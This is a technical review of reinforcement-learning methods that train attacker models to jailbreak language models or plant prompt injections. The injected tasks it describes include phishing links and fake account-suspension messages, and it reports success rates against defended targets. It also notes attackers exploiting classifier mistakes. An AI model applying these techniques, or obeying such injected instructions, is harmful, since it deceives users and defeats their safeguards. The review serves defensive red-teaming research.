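Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly, which have little safety training. The success rate dropped sharply against safety-trained models. Lee and colleagues suspected that too few prompts earned a substantial reward against them.

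The two factors in the reward were also hard to balance. The paper lists three prompts that nearly always drew toxic replies. Two had log-probabilities of −83 and −88 under π_ref, and the third, a shorter prompt, had −26. An attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would generate the third more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. Lowering β gives toxicity more weight but also encourages strange text that exploits the classifier's mistakes.

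Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They saved every prompt from the first stage with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100, then trained the original attacker to imitate the saved prompts with supervised learning. This training weights all saved prompts equally, so the final attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward. As in DiveR-CT, any attack above a threshold counts as good enough.

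For Llama 2, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second took two. The second stage also made the choice of β less important. Across values from 0.01 to 1, the attacker lost either diversity or success after the first stage but kept both after the second.

### Results against five targets

The main attacker was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The targets were GPT-2, Dolly, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. REINFORCE with a KL penalty collapsed to almost a single prompt. The curiosity-driven attacker, which had an entropy bonus and novelty rewards, found less diverse attacks than the GFlowNet on GPT-2 and Dolly, and found none on Gemma or Llama 2.

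Lee and colleagues also took attackers trained against Gemma 2B and tried their prompts on ten other models. The table gives success rates on Gemma and three of the ten. For two of the baselines, the paper reports two different figures on Gemma.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B (training target) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with five examples | 18% or 27% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
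| Supervised training on known attacks | 4% or 15% | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

REINFORCE's one prompt worked on Mistral but failed on the other nine models, so a high success rate on one model may not carry over to others. The full method's prompts worked at least 23% of the time on every model. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 succeeded against GPT-4o.

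The zeros for the curiosity-driven attacker are weaker evidence against novelty rewards than they look. Beutel and colleagues used the same method with a much larger attacker and a different reward, and averaged 69% against GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of classifier also matters. When Lee and colleagues trained their own attacker with a hate-speech classifier, it produced prompts that Llama 2 refused but that the classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.96. REINFORCE and the curiosity-driven attacker exploited the same weakness. Lee and colleagues therefore used Llama Guard, a model built to judge whether replies are safe, for safety-trained targets.

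They also fine-tuned copies of Gemma, each to refuse the attacks one method had found. The copy trained on the full method's attacks resisted attacks it had not seen. Attacks from the prompting baseline succeeded against it 1.7% of the time, compared with 15% against the copy trained on that baseline's attacks.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-stage method with newer small models. Attack success rose from 8% after the initial supervised training to 79% after both stages, and the prompts became less similar to one another. The paper does not report the two stages separately.

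### A KL penalty has the same target

Lee and colleagues present proportional sampling as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which they say tends to concentrate on the outputs with the highest reward. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has a target distribution. Its objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x))

Define a distribution

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

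where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log π*(x) − β log π_ref(x) + β log Z. When this replaces r(x) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the optimum, and training under a KL penalty amounts to fitting the policy to π*.

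The GFlowNet's reward, exp(L(x)/β) × π_ref(x), is the numerator of π* with r(x) = L(x), so sampling in proportion to it is optimal under a KL penalty when the reward is the logarithm of the toxicity score. Without a reference policy, sampling in proportion to any positive score f is optimal under an entropy bonus with r = β log f. Lee and colleagues note in a footnote that, for sequences, GFlowNets are equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Any advantage of GFlowNets must therefore come from the shape of the reward, the training data or the optimiser.

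### Where a difference can come from

The paper states the baselines' objective as maximising the toxicity score itself. On a well-defended target, raising the score from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to that reward, which a novelty term can easily outweigh. The same increase adds 2.3 to the logarithm of the score, as much as going from 0.1 to 1. Using the raw score may partly explain why the curiosity-driven attacker found nothing on Gemma and Llama 2. Perez and colleagues also used a logarithm, but theirs magnified differences near a score of 1, where the attacker already succeeds.

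PPO learns from fresh samples, so an attack that the policy has stopped producing no longer affects training. Trajectory balance can also learn from samples produced by other policies or by older versions of the same one, as Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. In their system, several copies of the model search at once and add their samples to a shared buffer, from which one trainer learns. This made training at least four times faster. They warn, however, that replaying only the samples with the highest reward can cause mode collapse.

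GFlowNets and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning use similar loss functions, despite the different names. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) recasts GFlowNet training as a reinforcement-learning problem and finds that standard entropy-regularised algorithms are competitive on it. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) proves that one GFlowNet loss with a reference policy equals, up to a constant factor, the loss of Trust-PCL, an older reinforcement-learning method.

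Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, still improved results by changing the loss. They blamed much of the instability of GFlowNet training on the need to learn Z, so they compared prompts in pairs:

[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

Z cancels in the ratio, and the optimum stays the same. On fresh samples, the average update has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 attacks with each method and grouped the successful ones by similarity of meaning:

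| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO, curiosity-driven | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Most of this gain probably came from changing the target rather than the loss. With π_ref in the reward, the old loss found 14 distinct attacks and the pairwise loss found 20. Kwon and colleagues then removed π_ref and instead gave zero reward to any prompt whose least likely tokens were too improbable, so unusual prompts that passed this check kept their full reward. The old loss then found 67 distinct attacks and the pairwise loss found 108. Without any fluency check, neither loss found any attacks, because the attackers drifted into gibberish that the classifier gave some reward.

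GFlowNet attackers can also collapse. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that theirs kept to a few categories of harm that were easy to trigger. They print three of its prompts, all of which ask how to locate a person or their home. To fix this, they regularly fine-tuned the target to refuse the attacks found so far, and restarted the attacker from its original state each time. The new attacks succeeded 31% of the time against a model trained to resist the plain GFlowNet's attacks, while the plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained to resist the new ones. The procedure took only 6% more computation.

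### When the target itself is narrow

If training matches a target distribution, a policy can lose its diversity because the target has none. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this is the usual case. Under the optimum π*, the odds between two outputs are

π*(x₁)/π*(x₂) = (π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂)) × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β)

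If the reference model gives two attacks the same probability, their odds depend only on the exponential term, as they did for levers A and B. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 again give odds of about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the odds are about 10⁴³ to 1, so a policy that has learned this target perfectly will in practice produce only the attack with the higher reward.

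Equal rewards cause a different problem. Many tasks give a reward of either 1 or 0, so the exponential is 1 for any two successful outputs, and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

When the rarer of two outputs has the higher reward, one value of β makes them equally likely. In an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, that value is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed that the policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With many outputs, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

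Other researchers blame the way training approaches the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points to the direction of the divergence, KL(π‖π*), which averages over the policy's own samples and so gives only a small penalty for missing part of the target. If a policy reproduces one of two equally large groups of attacks and never produces the other, its divergence is log 2. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty equivalent to losing only 0.07 of reward. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π*‖π), would be infinite. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model has the same optimum in either direction. This is true, but real training usually stops before reaching the optimum.

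One of their experiments suggests that the target is not the whole explanation. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. By their formula, the odds should have stayed at the original model's, which favoured 1. Instead, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, apparently 2 in a few cases. Random drift during training, of the kind Williams described, could produce this result.

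### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the target gives all good outputs the same probability. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good outputs in a batch, it takes the one that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z. Every good output x then receives the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(x))

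while the other outputs keep their original rewards. Suppose two attacks both earn 1, with reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. At β = 0.1 the common one is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, and the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 × log 100, or 1.46. The extra 0.46 multiplies its weight in the target by exp(4.6) = 100, which exactly cancels its disadvantage.

On the number task, many runs with MARA gave 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format. The gains on harder tasks were smaller. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers in ten attempts after ordinary training, and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty (the standard error was about 0.25). Scores from a separate reward model also rose, but the average distance in meaning between answers did not. In a drug-design test, MARA found 6,834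 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but they covered no more structural families.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related fix, which divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Rare successes then count for more in each update, which cancels the advantage common outcomes get from being sampled more often. The policy therefore learns to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward, without a GFlowNet.

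GX-Chen and colleagues did not test MARA on red-teaming, where it could have side effects. The bonus for rarity grows with every unlikely token. Lee and colleagues' list of successful prompts includes two with log-probabilities of −26 and −83. At β = 0.1, the rarer one would get 5.7 more reward than the other, a difference several times the reward for a successful attack. Strange text that fools the classifier would get the same kind of bonus. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual successful outputs, so a strategy with a thousand successful wordings would get a hundred times the share of one with ten. And since MARA changes the rewards only of outputs that the model has sampled, it cannot help an attacker that has not yet found a successful prompt.

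## PISmith: finding attacks when success is rare

Novelty rewards and GFlowNets can diversify an attacker's attacks only after it has found some that work. Against a well-defended target, nearly every attempt fails, and the attacker may stop varying its attempts before it has learned what works. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO for this situation, mainly by adding an entropy bonus. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that such a bonus helps in red-teaming.

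### The attacks and the target

PISmith writes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data a model reads. Beutel and colleagues also tested this kind of attack. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the model only has to refuse. *PIPETTE* explains that in an indirect prompt injection the user is innocent, so the model must ignore the hidden instruction while still using the data around it. Developers already train models against attackers like PISmith. OpenAI used one called GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that on its hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark, the new model failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier.

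Yin and colleagues' main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had hardened against injections. According to *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the developers put simulated injections into the model's data, then trained it to prefer responses that carry out the user's request over ones that obey the injection.

The attacker was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It was given the user's request, the data and an injected task, and wrote text to insert into the data. The injected tasks were to add a phishing link, promote a product, falsely tell the user that access was suspended, or fake a system failure. The reward was 1 if a judge model found that the target had carried out the injected task, and 0 otherwise. Two people who checked 200 cases agreed with the judge on 196, so misjudged replies are less of a concern here than in the experiments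 with toxicity classifiers.

### The sparse-reward trap

GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and some fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a group of K attempts contains both outcomes with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

a formula that Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, use to analyse PISmith's limits. PISmith uses groups of 15. The probability is then 54% at a success rate of 5%, 14% at 1% and 1.5% at 0.1%. The main training run used 100 examples ten times each, which makes 1,000 groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 15 of those groups would teach the attacker anything, unless the rate rose during training.

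The few successes then strongly influence the update. One success among 15 attempts gets an advantage of +3.7, while each failure gets −0.27. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful prompt, including those that didn't contribute to its success. The attacker starts to reuse that prompt's features, so its attempts become more alike and it is less likely to find a different attack. If the prompt worked because of something particular to one document, its copies fail on the others. Soon most groups contain 15 similar failures, so every advantage in them is zero and learning stops.

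When plain GRPO was trained against Meta-SecAlign, its entropy collapsed while its average reward stayed close to zero. In mathematics training, by contrast, most of the accuracy gain comes while entropy is falling.

### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

Plain GRPO has a KL penalty, which combines an entropy bonus with a pull towards the reference policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

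The second term is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(x) log π_ref(x). It measures how unlikely the attacker's prompts are, on average, under the reference model. This is the general-purpose model the attacker started from, which has no particular skill at attacking.

Suppose 1,000 prompts work, and the reference gives each a probability of one in a million. An attacker that always writes the same one has zero entropy and a cross-entropy of 13.8 nats, so its divergence from the reference is 13.8 nats. If it uses all 1,000 equally, its entropy is 6.9 nats and the divergence falls to 6.9. The penalty therefore favours variety, but it would fall to zero if the attacker returned to the reference, whose attempts the defence blocks. When every attempt in a group fails, the reward provides no gradient, and the penalty alone moves the attacker back towards its starting point.

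Yin and colleagues therefore dropped the cross-entropy and kept the entropy. The cross-entropy helps a chat model stay useful for other tasks, but an attacker does not need to keep its general abilities. Their case against the penalty relies on this derivation, since they did not test removing the penalty alone.

### A bonus with a cap

Without the anchor, the attacker's entropy can explode, because the bonus keeps raising it while nearly all attempts fail and the reward gives almost no gradient. The prompts then become too incoherent to get the target to carry out a task.

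PISmith prevents this by applying the bonus only while the attacker's token entropy is below a cap, set to 0.5 nats in the experiments. That is equivalent to choosing among about 1.65 equally likely tokens at each position, so the cap allows little randomness at any one point but much variety over a whole prompt. The adaptive bonus that Liu and colleagues tested against entropy collapse also switched on only when entropy fell below a target. Unlike SIREN's penalty, neither method pushes entropy back down if it rises too far for some other reason.

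What PISmith adds is a coefficient that depends on the mean reward r̄, the share of current attempts that succeed. Below a threshold of 0.5,

β = 0.001 + 0.009 × (0.5 − r̄)/0.5

and above the threshold β stays at 0.001. The bonus is therefore strongest when the attacker has the least success to learn from. Its maximum, 0.01, is twice the value at which a plain bonus made entropy explode in Jiang and colleagues' mathematics runs, which had no cap.

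### Giving rare successes more weight

A second mechanism multiplies the advantage of each successful attempt and leaves the failures unchanged. The multiplier follows the same kind of schedule as the coefficient:

| Mean reward | Entropy coefficient, below the cap | Multiplier for successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 5 (no successes to multiply) |
| 0.1 | 0.0082 | 4.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.0055 | 3 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.001 | 1 |

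The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so 14 failures at −0.27 each cancel out a lone success at +3.7. Yin and colleagues argue that this gives the failures too much weight, because a failure rules out one wording while a success reveals a weakness in the defence. The multiplier raises the lone success's advantage to about +16.7 and leaves the failures' total at −3.7.

GRPO already gives rare successes more weight, since the advantage of a success is +1 when half the group succeeds and larger when fewer do. Raising that advantage further should make the attacker collapse sooner unless something else maintains its entropy, because training on positive advantages alone drove entropy almost to zero in the mathematics experiments by Jin, Gao and colleagues.

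### What each mechanism contributes

Yin and colleagues removed each mechanism in turn and measured how often a single attempt succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B, averaged over 13 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover answering questions, summarising, completing code and working with search results or long documents.

| Version | Average single-attempt success |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, with KL penalty | 0.05 |
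| Up-weighting, no entropy bonus | 0.09 |
| Entropy bonus, no up-weighting | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.87 |

The bonus accounts for most of the improvement. Up-weighting adds 0.30 with the bonus but almost nothing without it, as one would expect if a collapsed attacker has few successes to up-weight. The paper gives one figure per version and no spread across repeated runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

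The comparison does not test the parts of the bonus separately, because no version combines a cap with a constant coefficient. The closest substitute is EPO, an existing agent-training method that Yin and colleagues adapted to their attacker and describe as holding entropy near a fixed target. EPO scored 0.50 and full PISmith scored 0.87, a gap they attribute to PISmith's reward-dependent schedule. But PISmith without up-weighting scored only 0.57, so most of the gap probably comes from up-weighting.

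The PISmith paper also tested a rule from DAPO that discards any group whose attempts all earn the same reward. It reached 0.14. Against a strong defence, the rule discards nearly every group at first. Those groups carry no reward signal, but PISmith keeps them, so its entropy bonus still acts on them.

Varying one setting at a time gave these success rates:

| Setting | Lower value | Default | Higher value |
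|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy cap | 0.75 (cap 0.2) | 0.87 (cap 0.5) | 0.78 (cap 1.0) |
| Reward threshold | 0.78 (threshold 0.2) | 0.87 (threshold 0.5) | 0.81 (threshold 0.8) |
| Largest multiplier | 0.67 (multiplier 2) | 0.87 (multiplier 5) | 0.20 (multiplier 10) |

The cap works across a fivefold range, which makes this bonus much easier to set than the plain ones used in mathematics training. The multiplier is more sensitive, and doubling it to 10 gave a far worse result than leaving it out. Yin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a handful of successes, the problem they set out to avoid. They did not report results for other values of the entropy coefficient. They also compared settings on the benchmarks used for the main result, which may slightly inflate the 0.87, though the same settings worked in their tests on agents.

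### How it compares with other attacks

The strongest rival was RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which also trains an attacker with GRPO. It deals with rare success by training against an undefended model and the defended one together, so that some attempts earn a reward. Three other rivals, TAP, PAIR and a search based on a list of known strategies, do no training. They use a language model to refine the attack on each test case over dozens of queries. These are the averages for the same target and benchmarks:

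| Attack | Success, single attempt | Success within ten attempts | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined fixed templates | 0.07 | Not reported | Not reported |
| TAP | 0.11 | Not reported | 82,110 |
| PAIR | 0.16 | Not reported | 74,460 |
| Strategy search | 0.21 | Not reported | 194,140 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.05 | 0.13 | 32,000 |
| RL-Hammer | 0.48 | 0.70 | 47,000 |
| PISmith | 0.87 | 1.00 | 32,000 |

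For the three search methods, a whole search counts as a single attempt. PISmith trained on only one of the 13 benchmarks, so most of its success came on unfamiliar tasks. The gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer in single-attempt success was widest on Passage Retrieval, a long-document test, where PISmith succeeded 87% of the time and RL-Hammer 6%. On another long-document test, where the user demanded only the answer, PISmith succeeded 61% of the time and RL-Hammer 1%.

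PISmith's lead shrinks or disappears where attacks succeed more easily. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent takes a single harmful step, PISmith scored 0.99 against Meta-SecAlign and RL-Hammer scored 0.98. Against a 4-billion-parameter model with no defence, the strategy search succeeded 99% of the time and a single PISmith attempt 92%. The search also beat a single PISmith attempt, by 0.58 to 0.49, when a filter removed suspicious text from the data. This pattern supports Yin and colleagues' explanation, because a method for handling sparse rewards should help most when successes are rare.

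An attack on AgentDojo succeeds only if the agent chooses the right tool and fills in the right details. PISmith's single attempts succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23% and 2% for the best fixed template. The paper does not report results for other trained attackers on this benchmark.

Other groups have since used PISmith with mixed results. Peng and colleagues ran its published code, which succeeded within ten attempts on 94.0% of test cases against a 27-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and on 9.0% against their own defence, SecOPD. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PISmith improved substantially when trained on its full published schedule, but the benchmark's own attack remained the strongest against eight defences.

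### When no attempt succeeds

Both mechanisms need some attempts to succeed. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to up-weight, and the bonus keeps the attempts varied without steering them towards success. Random exploration had the same limit on DeepSea. PISmith's main training run makes 15,000 attempts, so an attack the policy writes once in 100,000 attempts would probably never appear.

PISmith reached this limit against two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, where its success rate was zero. *Climbing the Hill* overcame it by using PISmith to train the attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets. Before its final stage of training, this attacker succeeded on 1.9% of single attempts against Terra on the training tasks. After that stage, it succeeded within ten attempts on 45% of test cases. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, changes the reward instead, replacing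 the yes-or-no signal with a learned score based on comparing candidates, so that an attacker can learn which failures came closer to succeeding.

A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe. The attacker trained on the series of targets succeeded within ten attempts on 87% of agent tasks against a model with Peng and colleagues' defence, without training on that model. The 9.0% came from a different benchmark, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the defence is weaker than it appeared in the first test.

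### What the success rates leave out

A success rate of 0.87 does not show how many strategies the attacker found, since a single one could produce it. On the 13 benchmarks, the attacker's instructions specified the kind of deception to use, so much of the search was probably for effective ways to carry it out. All the trained attackers received these instructions, which keeps the comparison among them fair.

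PISmith's schedule also gives the attacker little incentive to look for a second strategy. Once half of the attacker's attempts succeed, the entropy coefficient has fallen to a tenth of its maximum, however many strategies those successes use. The entropy bonus measures the randomness of tokens, which the attacker can produce by rewording a known attack. *PIPETTE* reports that PISmith's successful attacks reuse a few strategies.

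## AdvGRPO: more entropy, the same attack strategy

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) added an entropy bonus modelled on PISmith's to an attacker that kept reusing a few framings. They then measured its success rate and read its attacks. With the bonus, the attacker's token entropy ended more than 50% higher than without it and its success rate ten points lower, but its strategies were much the same.

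### Three attackers that differ in entropy control

AdvGRPO uses GRPO to train an attacker and a defender in alternation. The diversity study trained only attackers, each a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The attacker had one message to make GPT-4.1 comply with a harmful request from the standard AdvBench collection. A judge model scored GPT-4.1's reply for relevance, harm and detail. A second reward, with half the weight, scored the attacker's prompt for coherence, keeping to the request and following the strategy in its instructions.

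The researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps each:

- One had no entropy control.
- One had PISmith's adaptive bonus, with a higher entropy cap of 2 nats. The bonus applied only to the first five tokens of the prompt, where the researchers expected the attacker to settle on a strategy.
- One used OPEFO, which reweights updates so that the predicted rises and falls in entropy cancel.

Each attacker then wrote eight prompts for every request in a held-out test set:

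| Measure | No control | Adaptive bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy, in nats | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

A token entropy of 1.02 nats is equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each position, and 1.60 nats to choosing among five. A lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording. Embedding diversity is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the eight prompts for one request, so a higher score means the prompts differ more in meaning.

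The bonus improved both measures of diversity but reduced the success rate by 10.5 points. An attacker with the same basic setup scored 79.1% in the paper's main evaluation and 83.9% here, so differences of a few points may be noise. The drop with the bonus is about twice that 4.8-point gap, but it comes from a single run.

The bonus was also hard to tune. Entropy held steady with a maximum coefficient of 0.1, but at 0.15 it exploded despite the cap, and the prompts became incoherent. OPEFO avoided the explosion but had little to correct, because the predicted rises and falls in entropy never differed by more than about 12% of their total.

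Bullwinkel and colleagues then inspected the attacker's prompts. Both without entropy control and with OPEFO, the attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. With the entropy bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work. The researchers considered these differences superficial because every version placed the same request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

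Even the attacker trained without entropy control finished with 1.02 nats of entropy. In the mathematics runs of Jin, Gao and colleagues, GRPO with the usual clipping limits reduced entropy to between 0.02 and 0.12 nats. The AdvGRPO paper describes entropy as collapsing steadily without regularisation, but the attacker's final entropy was higher than the 0.89 nats at which the OPEFO run began. An attacker can therefore settle on a few strategies while still choosing tokens fairly randomly.

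### Entropy of strategy and entropy of wording

When each prompt uses exactly one strategy, its probability is that of the strategy times that of the wording given the strategy. Taking logarithms and averaging over the attacker's prompts turns this product into the sum mentioned earlier:

H(prompt) = H(strategy) + H(wording given strategy)

An entropy bonus rewards the sum, so the attacker can earn it from either term.

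An attacker with four strategies and 1,000 wordings of each has 4,000 possible prompts. If it uses them all equally often, its entropy is log 4,000, or 8.29 nats, of which 1.39 come from the choice of strategy and 6.91 from the wording. If it drops three strategies and uses the remaining 1,000 prompts equally often, it keeps 6.91 nats, or 83% of the maximum. At β = 0.01, the lost entropy reduces its reward by 0.014, which it recovers if the remaining strategy succeeds only 1.4 percentage points more often than the four did on average.

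The choice of strategy contributes even less to average token entropy in a long prompt. Over 100 tokens, the 1.39 nats from choosing evenly among four strategies is 0.014 nats per token, about one-fortieth of the gap between 1.02 and 1.60 nats in AdvGRPO. Going from one strategy to four therefore barely changes the average. Over the first five tokens, the same 1.39 nats is 0.28 nats per token, so it made sense to concentrate the bonus there. But prompts that use the same strategy can open in many ways, and the bonus rewards a new opening as much as a new strategy.

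### Why the strategy with more wordings takes over

An entropy bonus can also favour one strategy over another that works equally well. At the regularised optimum, each prompt has probability exp(r(x)/β)/Z. If strategy s has n(s) wordings that all earn the reward r(s), adding up their probabilities gives

P(s) = n(s) exp(r(s)/β) / Z

If two strategies are equally successful, but the first has 1,000 wordings and the second has 10, the first makes up 1,000/1,010, or 99%, of the attempts. The second would need an extra reward of β log 100 to get an equal share, which is 0.46 at β = 0.1. At that β, if the first strategy worked 60% of the time and the second always worked, the first would still make up 65% of the attempts.

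*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proved a general form of this result while studying molecule design. A program can assemble the same molecule in many different orders. If n(x) sequences of steps lead to molecule x, a method that treats each sequence as a separate outcome produces x with probability proportional to n(x) times the reward of x. Large molecules can then become exponentially more likely than small ones, because there are many more ways to build them. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) attributes the same bias to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

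Length causes the same problem for prompts. Even with only two options per token, a strategy that takes 60 tokens has about a million times as many wordings as one that takes 40. At β = 0.1, that difference is worth 1.4 units of reward, more than the reward for a successful attack. Training would therefore tend to favour an elaborate cover story over a short trick.

GFlowNets avoid the bias when generating molecules because their training accounts for different sequences that produce the same molecule. A GFlowNet that writes attacks, like the one Lee and colleagues trained, does not correct for different wordings of the same strategy, because it treats every prompt as a separate outcome. Such a correction would need a way to recognise that two prompts use the same strategy.

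These shares apply when the objective counts the entropy of the whole prompt. AdvGRPO's entropy bonus is part of the loss and doesn't count the entropy of later words, so the bias is milder. If two equally successful strategies diverge at the first word, each one's share at the optimum depends on how many first words it allows. A strategy with 30 possible first words would get ten times the share of one with three.

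### One target, five tokens and a reading by eye

The derivation shows how entropy can rise without new strategies. It is less certain that this happened in AdvGRPO, because the study used only one target and one run per setting. The study also did not test PISmith's full method. The attacker kept a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, which PISmith drops, and the bonus covered only five tokens. PISmith is also meant for targets that almost never fail, but the untrained attacker already succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 23% of requests.

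The reward may have encouraged the attacker to keep to one approach. The attacker's instructions described a strategy, and a prompt that did not use it could receive at most half of the prompt score. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, but did not test this.

They also judged by eye whether attacks used the same strategy, and the answer depends on how finely one divides the strategies. Presenting a request as part of a novel is similar to presenting it as part of a screenplay, but a request that claims to come from a security consultant might get past a defence that blocks fiction. A count based on an agreed list of strategies would have been more convincing.

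Embedding diversity can't show whether AdvGRPO's attacks varied in strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this diversity measure responds to strategy, using attacks on 50 requests, two lists of strategies and two embedding models. Changing only the strategy raised the average distance between prompts by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request raised it by 0.28 to 0.37. AdvGRPO's gain from 0.30 to 0.34 is smaller than the effect of a complete change of strategy. It could mean that some pairs of prompts used different strategies, or that all pairs differed a little more in wording.

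### Narrowing without an assigned strategy

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the loss of diversity with an attacker of the same size and a different defender. After 24 attacker updates, the average distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value in three runs, while success kept rising. In the follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker's instructions named no strategy and it was rewarded only for success. Its attacks still became less diverse, so the problem can occur without an assigned strategy.

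In the follow-up's main run, the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same request fell from 0.21 to 0.11. But they shared only about 5% of their three-word sequences after the first iteration, and this overlap hardly changed, so a measure based on such sequences would not have detected the narrowing in meaning.

The attacks did converge on one opening, with 83% to 88% of them starting with the same four words in the last four iterations. From the seventh iteration on, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the rest. An entropy bonus on the first few tokens, like AdvGRPO's, would work against this sign of narrowing, but it could do so by varying only the opening.

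Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward for success. From the first iteration onwards, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks. New attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, even when the defender never changed. Rewarding success would pull the attacker towards that cluster. The evidence is correlational because Tava did not vary the reward. Each setting in the follow-up also had only one run.

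In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategy types became more even, going from the equivalent of 2.5 equally common types to 3.6. But the embedding distance between attacks of the same type on the same request fell from 0.21 to 0.13. An attacker can therefore use a wider range of strategies while its prompts of the same type become more alike, so a fall in embedding distance doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of strategies.

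### A defender trained on narrow attacks

A narrow attacker may also produce a defender that resists only familiar attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter defender together with their attacker and tested it on four outside collections of attacks. They compared it with AdvGame, an earlier method that trains both models by preference optimisation. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

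| Defender | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Trained with AdvGRPO | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| Trained with AdvGame | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

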